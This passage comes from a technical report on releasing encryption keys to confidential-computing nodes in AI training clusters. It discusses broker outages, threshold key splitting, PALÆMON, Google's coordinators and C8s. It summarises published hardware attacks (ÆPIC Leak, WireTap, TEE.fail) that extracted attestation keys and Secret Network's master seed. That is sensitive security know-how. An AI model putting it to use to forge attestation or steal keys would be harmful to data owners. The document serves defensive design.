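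In that incident, virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but AWS had trouble launching new ones until 1:50 p.m. Pacific time on 20 October. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, took longer to recover because the credentials on some of its machines expired, and automated software tried to replace those machines but could not launch the replacements. AWS finished restoring the affected clusters at 4:05 a.m. the next day, almost 14 hours after the main incident ended. An operator of a training cluster should avoid automatically replacing running nodes during a broker outage, because a running node may still have its key in memory and its replacement would have to request one from the broker.

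The Azure incident of 3 February began when a mistaken security change by Microsoft blocked access to storage that VMs need during setup. When Microsoft restored access, many delayed jobs resumed together and overloaded the managed identity service in East US. Automatic retries then moved to West US and overloaded the service there too. Engineers added capacity twice, but this did not solve the problem, so they removed all traffic, repaired the servers and let requests back in gradually.

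Microsoft does not name Key Vault in its account of that incident, but a confidential VM that relied on a managed identity could not have obtained its key without a token. If thousands of nodes in a training cluster restarted together, they could send a similar surge of requests to their broker.

### Copies and several regions

Running several copies of a broker protects against an outage only if the copies are far enough apart. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes a thunderstorm in May 2026 that cut mains power to data centres in all three of the West US 2 region's availability zones, which are groups of data centres that Microsoft designs to fail separately. The backup generators worked, but cooling faults shut down equipment in at least one data centre in each zone.

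Copies in several regions would survive such a storm, as long as they do not share a hidden dependency. During the AWS outage, Redshift customers in every region temporarily could not run queries with IAM user credentials, because Redshift relied on an identity service in northern Virginia.

Identical settings can also cause separate systems to fail together. Microsoft runs isolated versions of Azure for the US government and for China. On 8 December 2025, automated software in one cloud replaced a key that Azure's management service was still using, and the same thing happened in the other cloud about three hours later. The service could no longer read its authorisation rules, and management operations failed in both clouds. Microsoft had created the two keys on the same day in February with the same mistaken setting.

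Running more copies of the broker reduces security because each copy holds the keys or has permission to use them. A copy in another region can add administrators, backups and network connections, and perhaps another government with legal power over the data centre. A software flaw such as the open policy endpoint would be present in every copy.

The copies also have to apply the same current rules. In the AWS outage, DynamoDB replicas in other regions kept answering requests, but changes were slow to replicate to and from northern Virginia. If a broker kept its policies in such a database, an administrator might withdraw a node's permission in one region while another region kept releasing keys to it. The broker could refuse requests whenever its rules might be out of date, but then losing contact between regions would cause an outage.

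### Cached keys

Cached keys help nodes through an outage much as stored settings helped some Azure network gateways in September 2026. Microsoft reports that the gateways could not retrieve their settings from a central service and lost their connections. After about 30 minutes, they switched to the last working settings they had stored locally and reconnected.

The drawback is slower revocation. Suppose that a node may use a cached key for *L* hours after each successful check with the broker, and that it repeats the check every *r* hours. Then:

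- the node can work through a broker outage of at least *L* − *r* hours
- a node that loses its permission can use the key for up to *L* more hours.

With *L* = 12 and *r* = 1, nodes would keep working through any outage of up to 11 hours, but a node with newly discovered malware could continue to decrypt data for up to 12 hours. A larger *L* extends both times. The limit works only if the node's software enforces it.

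Caches that empty at the same time can also overload the service behind them. On 29 September 2026, a software update in Azure's Sweden Central region cleared an internal service's caches at a busy time. Two further defects then caused most lookups to bypass the caches, and traffic to the service behind them rose to about 20 times its normal level. Azure OpenAI customers had intermittent failures for almost six hours. A broker's administrator could reduce this risk by giving each node's cache a slightly different expiry time.

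Caching public keys is much safer because it does not expose a secret key. In its reliability guide for Managed HSM, Microsoft recommends storing them locally and using them to encrypt or wrap data without contacting the HSM. A training node could then keep saving encrypted checkpoints during an outage, though it would need the HSM to read them back. But anyone who has the public key can also wrap a data key, so the node should sign its checkpoints to show where they came from.

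### Separate policy administrators

A company can have one group change policies and another run the broker, or require two people to approve each change, so that a thief who takes over one account cannot rewrite the release rules alone. These controls work only if the broker enforces them. The flaw in Trustee's policy endpoint bypassed the administrators, and someone who forged a token would not have needed to change a policy.

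Extra approval also slows urgent security work. When a flaw like those in Kata becomes public, the broker keeps accepting the vulnerable guest image until the approvers agree to remove its measurement. An outage can lengthen the delay. During the October 2025 outage, many AWS customers, including some outside northern Virginia, could not sign in to the management console for about an hour and a half.

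Companies can prepare for this with an emergency account that is allowed to change the policy on its own. Such an account brings back the risk that dividing control among administrators was supposed to remove, so companies should keep the account's credentials offline and set an alarm for any use. They should also test whether the account works when the provider's normal sign-in service is down.

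## Brokers designed to limit trust in their operators

Whoever runs an ordinary broker can read its memory or replace its software, even if rules restrict who may change its policies. PALÆMON, a research system that at least one company has used in production, addresses this by running the whole broker inside a TEE and giving a group of people control of each policy. In a service for advertising data, Google instead divided each decryption key between two companies.

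### PALÆMON's threat model

PALÆMON's design started from a conflict of interest between companies, as Gregor, Ozga and colleagues explain in *Trust Management as a Service* (2020). A software company had written a machine-learning engine, and its customer wanted to run it on rented servers to train models on confidential data. The software company was not supposed to see the data or the finished models, the customer was not supposed to see the code, and the cloud provider was not supposed to see any of it. The software company also wanted to limit how many models the customer could produce.

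Gregor and colleagues assume that any single person may be dishonest or careless, including developers, security experts and administrators with full control of a server. They also assume that at most *f* of *n* stakeholders misbehave at any one time, so if *f* + 1 approve a change, at least one of them is honest.

With five stakeholders, of whom up to *f* = 2 may be dishonest, a change needs three approvals. Two dishonest stakeholders cannot approve a bad change by themselves, and they cannot block a good one because the other three can approve it. The number of stakeholders, *n*, must be at least 2*f* + 1 for the honest ones to always be able to act without the dishonest ones.

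The threat model excludes denial of service, so PALÆMON does not stop a host from switching the broker off. It also excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

### Attesting the broker before use

PALÆMON runs in an Intel SGX enclave. A cloud provider can operate it, but clients check its measurement before sending it any secrets. No configuration setting can weaken its protection of those secrets, so a client who recognises the measurement knows how the broker will treat them. A client would learn much less from a measurement of Trustee's program, because an administrator can load the `allow-all` policy into the same program.

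Clients can check PALÆMON in two ways:

- **Directly.** When PALÆMON starts, it obtains a signed report from the Intel Attestation Service (IAS) that ties its measurement to its public key. The client checks Intel's signature and the measurement, then confirms that the broker's TLS certificate contains the same key.
- **Through a certificate authority.** An authority that runs in its own TEE checks the broker and issues it a certificate for a limited time. The client then has to check only the certificate.

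The authority's program contains the list of acceptable PALÆMON measurements. Altering the list would change the authority's own measurement, so each new version of PALÆMON requires a new version of the authority, which a board of stakeholders has to approve. Clients who don't trust that board can check the broker directly.

### The policy board

A PALÆMON policy lists the measurements of the programs that may receive its secrets, and can restrict those programs to particular machines. It can also name a board whose members each have a certificate and an approval service at a fixed web address. When a client asks to create, read, change or delete the policy, PALÆMON contacts the members and proceeds only if enough of them approve.

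A member can be a person, who should use two-factor authentication with a biometric check, or a program that inspects the source code behind a new measurement. Some members can have a veto, which the owner of a training dataset could use to block any change that would give the data to an unfamiliar program.

The enclave enforces the vote even against the server's administrator. The board can also approve a software update without creating a new key, which an immutable policy on Azure does not allow. But Gregor and colleagues write that policies typically require every member's approval. One unreachable member could then delay the removal of a vulnerable program's measurement.

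Policies can import a list of approved versions from another policy, which reduces this problem. If the provider of a Python image withdraws an unsafe version from its list, policies that import the list automatically stop accepting that version. Routine key release also does not require the board, so nodes can obtain keys while its members are away.

### How secrets reach an application

PALÆMON works with SCONE, software that runs existing programs in SGX enclaves without changes to their source code. A release has five steps:

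1. SCONE creates a key pair inside the program's enclave and obtains a signed report that ties the public key to the program's measurement.

2. It opens a TLS connection to PALÆMON with that key pair and sends the report and the name of a policy.

3. PALÆMON checks that the connection's key matches the report and that the policy allows this program on this machine.

4. PALÆMON sends back the secrets, the program's command-line arguments and environment variables, and the keys to its encrypted files.

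5. If a configuration file contains a placeholder for a secret, SCONE fills in the value inside the enclave's memory. The program reads the file as usual, and the host never sees the secret.

Because the arguments come from the policy, a malicious host cannot start an approved program with options that make it leak data.

PALÆMON also protects against rollback, in which the host restores an old copy of a program's files. The customer in the original case could have used rollback to reset the count of models it had produced. On a training cluster, a host could make a job resume from an old checkpoint. SCONE hashes all the program's files and sends PALÆMON the new hash whenever the program closes a file or exits. If the host restores old files, their hash does not match the latest one.

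### A crash counts as an attack

An attacker could defeat the rollback protection by running a second copy of PALÆMON with an old database. To prevent this, PALÆMON compares a version number *v* in its database with a hardware counter *c* that can only increase.

Suppose *v* and *c* are both 7. When PALÆMON starts, it checks that they match and raises *c* to 8. During a clean shutdown, it raises *v* to 8, so the next start succeeds. A second copy that starts before that shutdown finds *v* = 7 and *c* = 8, and exits. If two copies start at the same moment, both may read 7, but one raises *c* to 8 and the other raises it to 9, and the copy that gets 9 exits.

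After a crash, *v* is still 7 and *c* is 8, so PALÆMON will not restart. Gregor and colleagues accept this because they expect servers to be well maintained and have backup power, and operators to switch to another instance after an unplanned outage. But each instance encrypts its files with a key that only PALÆMON on the same machine can recover, and the paper does not cover moving an instance to another machine. A power failure could therefore leave the owner of a training run without its keys, unless they had a backup elsewhere.

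### Attestation speed

Gregor and colleagues tested PALÆMON on a rack of Dell PowerEdge R330 servers, each with an Intel Xeon E3-1270 v6 processor, 64 GB of memory and a 20 Gb/s network connection. Attestation through a local PALÆMON took about 15 milliseconds. Attestation through IAS took 280 milliseconds from the United States and 295 from Europe, mostly because of the wait for Intel's reply.

They also measured how many small programs they could start per second:

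| Set-up | Programs started per second |
|---|---|
| Without SGX | About 3,700 |
| SGX without attestation | About 100 |
| SGX with PALÆMON | About 90 |
| SGX with IAS | About 40, with 60 programs starting in parallel |

Most of the slowdown came from Intel's SGX driver, which made the programs wait in turn for protected memory. PALÆMON reduced the rate by only about 10% more. Because of the driver's limit, the test does not show how many machines one broker could serve.

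Running an application in an enclave can add far more overhead than attesting it. At a company that converts handwritten documents to text, the time to process an image rose from 323 to 1,202 milliseconds. The credential store Vault slowed less, keeping 61% of its normal throughput under PALÆMON. An existing key service might therefore be able to move into an enclave with an acceptable slowdown.

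### Remaining trust in Intel, the code and the board

PALÆMON's users still have to trust Intel, whose processors isolate the broker and sign its evidence. An attacker who extracts a processor's attestation key can forge evidence for an enclave that doesn't exist, as the Secret Network case illustrates. Gregor and colleagues expect new attacks on TEEs and plan to respond with updates or by excluding vulnerable processors.

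Users also depend on PALÆMON's code, because it counts the board's votes. A bug like Trustee's unprotected policy endpoint could let an attacker change a policy without any votes.

Finally, a board with too many dishonest members can approve a program that copies the secrets. It also needs to be hard for an attacker to compromise several members at once. If all five signed in through the same company's identity service, someone who stole one administrator account might be able to cast every vote.

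### Google's two coordinators

Privacy Sandbox was Google's attempt to support online advertising without tracking people across websites. For its Aggregation Service, browsers encrypted reports about users' activity and sent them to advertising companies. Each company could read only statistical summaries, which an approved program computed inside a TEE in the company's own cloud account.

That program needed a private key to decrypt the reports. Two organisations called coordinators each held part of it. NCC Group reviewed the AWS version of the system, and Bakos Lang, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Sandbox Aggregation Service and Coordinator*, describe how it worked:

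1. Coordinator A ran a Nitro Enclave that generated a key pair and split the private key into two parts.

2. The enclave encrypted both parts. For B's part, it used a key that coordinator B's AWS KMS gave only to the approved enclave, so A could not read that part.

3. Both coordinators signed the public key. Browsers checked both signatures before using it.

4. The advertising company's enclave fetched an encrypted part from each coordinator and used each coordinator's KMS to decrypt it. Both KMS policies required the measurement of an approved enclave image.

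5. The enclave combined the parts and decrypted the reports.

Google's *Coordinator Purpose In Aggregation Service* confirms that the private keys were available only inside a TEE. Each coordinator controlled its own attestation check, so a dishonest administrator at one could perhaps have rewritten that coordinator's KMS policy and read its part of the keys, but could not have edited the other coordinator's policy.

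NCC Group's consultants spent 82 person-days on the review. They built their own enclave images on top of the approved one but could not obtain any keys with them. They found one high-risk flaw. The code did not tie B's encrypted part to the matching public key, although the design document required it. An attacker might have been able to substitute a different public key or replay an old part. Google had fixed the flaw by April 2023.

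### Splitting a key by XOR

Google's service split the key with XOR, an operation that gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. A four-bit key shows how it works:

```text
Private key:                          1011
Random mask (coordinator B's part):   0110
Key XOR mask (coordinator A's part):  1101

A's part XOR B's part:                1011
```

Coordinator B's part reveals nothing because the enclave chose it at random, without using the key. Coordinator A's part does depend on the key, but A cannot tell which mask the enclave used. If the key were 0000, the mask would be 1101. If the key were 1111, the mask would be 0010. Each of the 16 possible keys fits exactly one mask, and all 16 masks were equally likely:

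Pr(A's part = 1101 | key = *k*) = 1/16 for every possible key *k*.

Seeing 1101 therefore doesn't make any key more likely. The same is true for a 256-bit key. Cutting the key in two would be much weaker, because someone who knew that the four-bit key began with 10 would have only four keys left to try.

The mask has to be unpredictable, because anyone who could guess it would need only A's part to recover the key. Splitting protects the key only while the parts are separate. The complete key existed in the enclave that generated it and later in every enclave that combined the parts. An attacker who could forge an approved enclave's evidence could have obtained both parts through the normal process.

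### Google, Accenture and AWS

Google ran one coordinator and the consulting company Accenture ran the other. Google's *Validating the security of the Aggregation Service* describes this split as consistent with the service's initial design. Accenture said that it had been fully operating its coordinator since 25 September 2023 and that Google had no special access to the keys there. The arrangement did not cover services on Google Cloud. An older Google status page said an independent coordinator for that platform was expected in the third quarter of 2024.

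The two coordinators were not fully independent of each other, because Google paid Accenture and supplied the software that both ran. Google published the source code, so outsiders could inspect it and compare it with the approved measurements.

Both coordinators also relied on AWS for their enclaves and key services, so the split gave little protection against AWS itself. Bakos Lang and colleagues report that the design depended on implicit trust in AWS and assumed that the chance of abuse by AWS was negligible.

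The service also needed both coordinators to be working. Bakos Lang and colleagues found few provisions for keeping it available. If one coordinator failed, enclaves could not retrieve the complete key, and jobs had to wait in a queue. According to Google's *How it works*, enclaves cached decryption keys for eight hours. A cached key would have let an enclave keep decrypting reports, but the enclave could not release a summary without first registering the job with both coordinators. Registration prevented companies from analysing the same reports repeatedly.

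### The end of the Aggregation Service

In October 2025, Google announced that it would retire much of Privacy Sandbox, including Attribution Reporting and Private Aggregation, the browser features that produced the encrypted reports (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). The same day, Google marked the Aggregation Service "Deprecate and remove" on its status page. The announcement gave no date for shutting down the coordinators.

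Chavez cited low adoption, and independent measurements support that explanation. Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and found that use of most of the features was already declining before the announcement. Chrome scheduled their removal for July 2026. Turner (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, writes that Private Aggregation was meant for a future without third-party cookies, which Chrome had since decided to keep. The closure is weak evidence against splitting keys, because none of these accounts attributes it to the coordinators.

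### Combining enclaves and split keys

Splitting a key between two operators protects it if one is dishonest, but both have to be available. PALÆMON needs only one broker and denies its operator access to the keys, but a flaw in Intel's hardware could expose them all.

A company could combine the two methods by running two brokers in TEEs from different makers and giving each broker one part of the key. A flaw in one maker's processors would then expose only one part. But if both brokers accepted evidence from nodes with the same type of processor, an attacker who could forge that evidence would obtain both parts.

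The owner of the model weights could also keep one part of the key on its own servers, much as some GPU fleets use a deposit service that the customer controls. The cloud provider could not decrypt the weights without the owner's part, but an outage on the owner's servers would stop key release.

### Threshold schemes

XOR can split a key among more than two operators. *XOR Seed Splitting ^ Theory and Practice* describes a method in which all parts but one are random masks, and the last part is the key XORed with every mask. An incomplete set of parts reveals nothing about the key, but losing any part makes the key unrecoverable.

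A threshold scheme splits a key into *n* parts so that any *k* of them can recover it. The best known is Shamir's secret sharing. For *k* = 2, it hides the secret as the starting value of a random straight line. Suppose that the secret is 7 and the random slope is 3, with all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11), so *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5.

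Each of three operators gets one of these values. Any two values determine the line. For example, *f*(1) and *f*(2) give a slope of 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. One value gives no information about the secret, because *f*(1) = 10 fits every possible secret from 0 to 10, each with a different slope. For a larger *k*, the scheme uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

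Google's documentation mentioned a possible switch to Shamir's scheme if the service ever had more than two coordinators. ElectionGuard's *Key Ceremony* describes a threshold system for encrypted data in which *k* trustees can together stand in for a missing one.

The gain in availability can be large. Suppose that each operator is unavailable 1% of the time and that a thief has a 5% chance of compromising each one during a 30-day training run. If all these events are independent, the results are:

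| Operators needed | Expected time without key release | Chance that thieves can recover the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 7.2 hours | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 14.3 hours | 0.25% |
| 3 of 3 | 21.4 hours | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 13 minutes | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 26 seconds | 0.12% |

Moving from two of two to two of three cuts the expected downtime from about 14 hours to 13 minutes. It also nearly triples the chance of theft, because thieves can succeed by compromising any of three pairs. Three of five improves on two of two in both respects, but the owner then has to find five organisations that can run a secure broker.

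Shared dependencies would reduce these gains. If all five operators used one cloud region that was down 0.1% of the time, its outages alone would add about 43 minutes of expected downtime over 30 days.

A threshold also makes it harder to cut off a compromised node. If the node needs both of two operators to get the key, either one can block it by refusing its requests. If it needs any three of five, at least three have to refuse, so an emergency change to the release policy has to reach at least three operators before it takes effect.

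## Secret Network and the risk of one key shared by every verified machine

Even when several operators split a key, every node that passes attestation receives the whole key. The clearest real case of a group receiving one key through attestation is Secret Network, a blockchain that gives all its nodes the same master secret. In 2022, researchers obtained that secret with a single server.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independently owned computers, called nodes, maintain together. On most blockchains, anyone can read the whole record. Secret Network is a blockchain that encrypts the data of its smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that can transfer digital money. Each node decrypts the data and runs the contracts inside an Intel SGX enclave, so that the node's owner cannot read the data.

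### How a node joins and receives the seed

The master secret is a 32-byte random value called the consensus seed. Secret Network has no central key broker. Every node's enclave has a copy of the seed, and existing nodes release it to newcomers. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX, describe the process:

1. The new node creates a temporary key pair.

2. It obtains an attestation report that Intel's attestation service has verified, and publishes the report and the public key on the blockchain.

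3. Existing nodes check Intel's response, compare the newcomer's measurement with their own, and check that its hardware is secure against known SGX flaws.

4. They encrypt the seed under the newcomer's public key and publish the result on the blockchain.

5. The newcomer's enclave decrypts the seed and seals it, which means that it encrypts the seed under a key available only to the enclave and saves it to disk. After a reboot, the node uses this copy and does not have to pass attestation again.

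These checks did not cover who owned the machine. A node needed a deposit of about $35,000 to propose new blocks of transactions, but could receive the seed just by passing attestation. The project allowed this so that companies could run nodes that answer queries about encrypted data.

Nodes derive other keys from the seed, including one that decrypts the messages users send to smart contracts and one that decrypts the stored results, such as account balances. The seed had not changed since the network launched its smart contracts in September 2020, so a node that joined two years later could decrypt everything since the launch. A thief could not use the seed to alter the blockchain or transfer other people's money.

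### One server in 2022

On 9 August 2022, researchers published ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in some Intel processors that exposes data from enclaves. Intel's attestation service still rated unpatched machines as trusted, because Intel gives manufacturers time to distribute updates. Van Schaik and colleagues bought one server with an affected processor, registered it by following the public instructions, and extracted the seed.

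*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the disclosure page on SGX.Fail, reports that the researchers obtained the seeds of both the main network and the test network. They signed a message with a key derived from the main network's seed to prove they had it, then disposed of the key material. On the main network, they decrypted only their own transactions, but with the seed they could have decrypted every private transaction since the chain began, revealing users' balances and payment histories. In The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022), Andrew Miller, one of the lead researchers, called the seed "the master decryption key for the whole network".

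Nobody knows whether anyone else obtained the seed. Secret Network (2022) reported that the flaw affected fewer than 5% of the nodes that had joined. About 20 vulnerable machines, including the researchers' own, had joined since the flaw became public, and the project traced nearly all the others to known participants. The project said it was "confident that no data leakage has occurred".

The evidence doesn't fully support that confidence. Registration records show only which machines joined, not what their owners did with them. SGX.Fail adds that the operator of a sound node could have passed the seed to a vulnerable machine without leaving any record on the blockchain. Secret Network considered such offline attacks implausible but did not explain why.

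Extracting the seed also requires no contact with the network. Someone who registered a vulnerable machine in September 2022 and copied its disk could extract the seed years later. Secret Network says it ejected the vulnerable nodes and deleted their secrets, but this would not have removed copies the owners had already made.

### Closing the network and changing the seed

On 4 October 2022, the network's developers withdrew the credential that new nodes used with Intel's attestation service. No new nodes could join until 2 November, when an upgrade admitted machines with unaffected processors. Existing nodes could still restart from their sealed copies of the seed. On a training cluster, the same measure would have prevented the operator from replacing failed servers for four weeks, unless the broker could already distinguish safe processors from vulnerable ones.

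Waiting for Intel to stop trusting unpatched machines would have taken longer. Intel had planned to do this by 7 March 2023, almost seven months after the flaw became public, but moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. A release policy that accepts any machine the manufacturer currently trusts can therefore admit machines with a publicly known flaw for months. SGX.Fail suggests that Secret Network could freeze registration automatically as soon as someone announces a new flaw.

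The network later moved to a new seed, which protects transactions made since then from anyone who has only the old one. The change could not protect earlier transactions, because their ciphertext is permanently public. Van Schaik and colleagues write that users should assume those earlier transactions are compromised.

Phala, a competing network, blamed the combination of vulnerable hardware and one key shared by every node, which made everyone's privacy depend on the least secure node. The more nodes receive the same key, the more likely it is that at least one is compromised.

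### PowerDVD and outdated machines

Van Schaik and colleagues also tested the key server for CyberLink's PowerDVD, a program that plays high-resolution Blu-ray films on computers and keeps the films' decryption keys in an SGX enclave. The server released keys even when the attestation result showed that a machine needed a security update.

CyberLink allowed this because a strict policy would have locked out many paying customers. The updates came as new firmware, which users had to install themselves, and manufacturers were slow to provide it. Across six manufacturers, the median time from a flaw becoming public to the release of a fix was 52 days.

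The researchers extracted an attestation key from one outdated computer and used it to sign false evidence. CyberLink's server then sent film keys to a copy of the program running outside SGX. The researchers recommend dividing customers into small groups with different keys, so that CyberLink can trace a leaked key to one group and revoke it without affecting everyone else.

### WireTap and the test network's seed

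In September 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack on Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors that requires physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the equipment is cheap and easy to buy, and that they extracted an attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status". Installing every available update would not have prevented this.

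The WireTap team obtained the same kind of secret as the 2022 attack, but only on Secret Network's test network. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, the team joined the network with forged evidence and received the consensus seed. Secret Network says the researchers assured it that they took nothing confidential from the main network. The team also broke Phala, the competitor that had diagnosed Secret Network's problem in 2022.

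After the 2022 attack, Secret Network restricted new nodes to server-class hardware to reduce its exposure, but WireTap worked on that class of hardware. The researchers recommended that networks require further permission before they trust a new node, and Secret Network did so. It suspended new registrations, created a list of trusted nodes and changed the seed again.

Secret Network then planned to admit other machines by a vote of its members, and to admit any machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud without a vote. This plan would keep strangers away from the physical servers, but the seed's secrecy would depend on Microsoft's staff and on the company's statement about where a machine is.

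### TEE.fail and forged evidence on newer processors

In October 2025, the same group published TEE.fail, which extends the attack to newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster* that a hobbyist with physical access could carry it out for less than $1,000. According to the forum analysis, it would take about 15 minutes.

The results differ between Intel and AMD:

| Target | What the researchers obtained | Consequence for key release |
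|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | The key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, from a fully updated machine | The attacker can forge evidence for any software, without a TEE |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors | A signing key from a program inside a confidential VM | The attacker can steal secrets from a genuine VM after the broker releases them |

In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the researchers mention both Intel and AMD and say that they obtained attestation keys "in some cases". The poster describes that result only for Intel, so it does not show that they could forge AMD evidence. A broker that accepted only AMD machines would still not be safe from someone with access to the server.

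An attacker who can forge Intel evidence can claim whatever measurements the release policy requires and receive the dataset or checkpoint key in ordinary memory. According to the forum analysis, the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. A policy that compares measurements with approved values would reject that report, but the attacker could copy the approved values into a forged one.

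The forgery also defeats GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's evidence to tie the GPU to the machine. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's evidence, presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while their programs ran without any TEE protection. A Trustee policy that required affirming results for a CPU and eight GPUs would have the same weakness if the attacker could obtain reports from eight genuine GPUs elsewhere.

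The researchers obtained Secret Network's master key again, this time without forging any evidence. They extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to get the seed. Better protection for attestation keys would not have stopped this, because the node was genuine and already had access to the secret. Chuang and colleagues do not say whether the node was on the main network or the test network.

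### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD do not dispute these results. Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its memory encryption does not protect against physical attacks of this kind, and it did not plan to assign WireTap a CVE number. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack, which affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no plans for a fix.

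Chuang and colleagues answer that this threat model doesn't match how people use the products. Many applications use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the server's operator, who has physical access to the machine. Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update, so the researchers expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

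Companies that run TEEs have defended their systems. Flashbots, whose software the researchers attacked in a laboratory, replied that the test did not represent its production system and that its threat model already accounted for such attacks. Secret Network argued that nobody can solder equipment to a server in a certified data centre, because the provider controls and monitors access.

That argument is reasonable for outsiders but much weaker for the provider's own technicians, or for a provider that a government has ordered to cooperate. The chip makers' exclusion is consistent, and they published it in advance. But it means attestation protects a key from the host's software and remote administrators, while the host's guards and procedures have to protect it from people in the building.

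Intel advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected. The platform's owner can help by identifying its platform certificates, which are specific to individual machines. A broker could then release keys only to processors on an approved list, as Chuang and colleagues also suggest. Secret Network and several other projects have started Proof of Cloud, a group whose members check that each other's servers are in secure data centres.

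### Strangers' machines and a laboratory's own

A training cluster differs from Secret Network mainly in who can add machines and who can touch them:

| | Secret Network in 2022 | Cluster in a laboratory's own building | Rented cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could add a machine | Anyone with hardware that passed attestation | The laboratory's staff | The host's staff, on the laboratory's order |
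| Who had physical access | Each node's owner | The laboratory's staff and contractors | The host's staff and contractors |
| What a thief needed besides the key | Nothing, because the encrypted data was public | A copy of the encrypted files | A copy of the encrypted files, which the host may store |

A laboratory that controls its building can list its own processors and refuse every other machine. A thief gains nothing by buying a server with the same type of processor and extracting its attestation key. They need physical access to one of the listed servers, which is far harder for a stranger to get but possible for an employee or a repair contractor. A list is less useful on a rented cluster if the laboratory wants protection from the host, because the host can open any of the listed servers.

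The comparison is closer for the key. If a training run uses one checkpoint key from start to finish, a node that joins in the last week can decrypt every checkpoint from the first week, just as a new node on Secret Network could read two years of transactions. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend several keys instead of a single master key.

A training run can follow this advice more easily than a blockchain can. Secret Network's nodes need the current state of every contract, but a restarted training node normally needs only the latest checkpoint. The laboratory could create a new checkpoint key each week and stop releasing the old ones to training nodes. A node compromised in week ten would then not expose the checkpoints from weeks one to nine unless it had kept their keys. The dataset key is harder to limit this way because nodes may read the same data throughout the run.

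Sealed copies of keys need the same protection as the keys. Van Schaik and colleagues warn that attackers can often get at an enclave's data long after the machine passed attestation. If a laboratory lets nodes seal keys to disk so that they restart faster, it should erase those disks before a server leaves the building for repair or resale.

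## Key release in fleets of GPU servers: C8s and Targon

C8s and Targon release keys to fleets of GPU servers, which makes them the closest published systems to a training cluster. C8s is a confidential version of Kubernetes from the company Confidential AI. Targon, by Manifold Labs, rents out GPUs in servers that other people own. The detailed accounts of both systems come from their builders, and neither company reports a training run across more than one server.

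### Cluster certificates in C8s

The nodes in a training job exchange data constantly, so each one needs proof that the others have passed attestation. If every pair of nodes in a 1,000-node cluster checked each other's evidence, the cluster would need almost 500,000 mutual checks. In C8s, a central service checks each workload and gives it a certificate that all the others accept.

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a Certificate Distribution Service (CDS) that runs in a confidential VM and acts as verifier, certificate authority and key broker. During cluster setup, the operator checks the CDS's evidence by hand and signs the first list of approved measurements. All later attestation in the cluster depends on this manual check.

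C8s can put each pod in its own confidential VM or run a whole node as one VM. Asad and colleagues consider the whole-node option attractive for training by a single customer. A GPU in confidential mode can serve only one VM, so pods can share GPUs only if they share a VM. A pod on such a node gets its certificate in five steps:

1. The node boots and sends evidence that includes a nonce from the CDS. The CDS checks the hardware maker's signature, the measurement and the firmware version. In the published design, the evidence from a GPU server also covers its GPUs.

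2. The CDS issues a credential to the node, where an attestation service runs inside the VM.

3. Before a container starts, a program on the node looks up the hash of its image in a signed list and blocks any image that isn't there.

4. The pod creates a key pair. The attestation service combines the node's hardware report with the image's hash, the pod's identity and the pod's public key, and signs the result.

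5. The CDS checks this combined evidence and issues a certificate for the pod's public key.

Pods then encrypt their connections to each other, and each side checks the CDS's signature on the other's certificate. Trustee's users could build something similar from its attestation tokens, but C8s makes it part of normal operation. This is the main thing C8s adds to single-machine key release.

A certificate lasts hours, and renewing it requires a new attestation. If the operator raises the minimum firmware version or withdraws an image, the affected pods drop out of the network when their certificates expire. C8s therefore needs no separate system for revoking certificates.

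Short certificate lifetimes make a cluster more dependent on the CDS. Asad and colleagues write that a CDS outage would stop new pods from joining but leave running ones unaffected until their certificates expire. With certificates that last only hours, a long outage would also disconnect running nodes, and losing one node can halt a training job.

### Three conditions for each key

The CDS releases a key only if all three of these conditions hold:

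- The VM has an approved measurement and sufficiently recent firmware.
- The container image is on the signed list.
- The rule for that key allows this combination of measurement and image.

A company could, for example, release its dataset key only to its training image and its checkpoint key to both the training and the evaluation image. Two companies could use the same physical servers without receiving each other's keys, because their images differ. But two jobs that run the same image would satisfy the same rule, a problem AWS also has with clusters that share an image and a role.

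### The deposit service and direct release

C8s has two ways to deliver a key. In its default mode, called wrapped brokering, the customer runs a key deposit service that holds the key:

1. The pod creates a temporary key pair and sends the CDS evidence that covers the public key.

2. The CDS checks the three conditions and forwards the request and the evidence to the deposit service.

3. The deposit service verifies the evidence again, up to the hardware maker's root certificate. It then encrypts the requested key under the pod's public key.

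4. The CDS passes the ciphertext to the pod, which decrypts it inside the TEE.

The customer can refuse any release, even one the CDS has approved, but this requires the deposit service to be available whenever a node needs a key.

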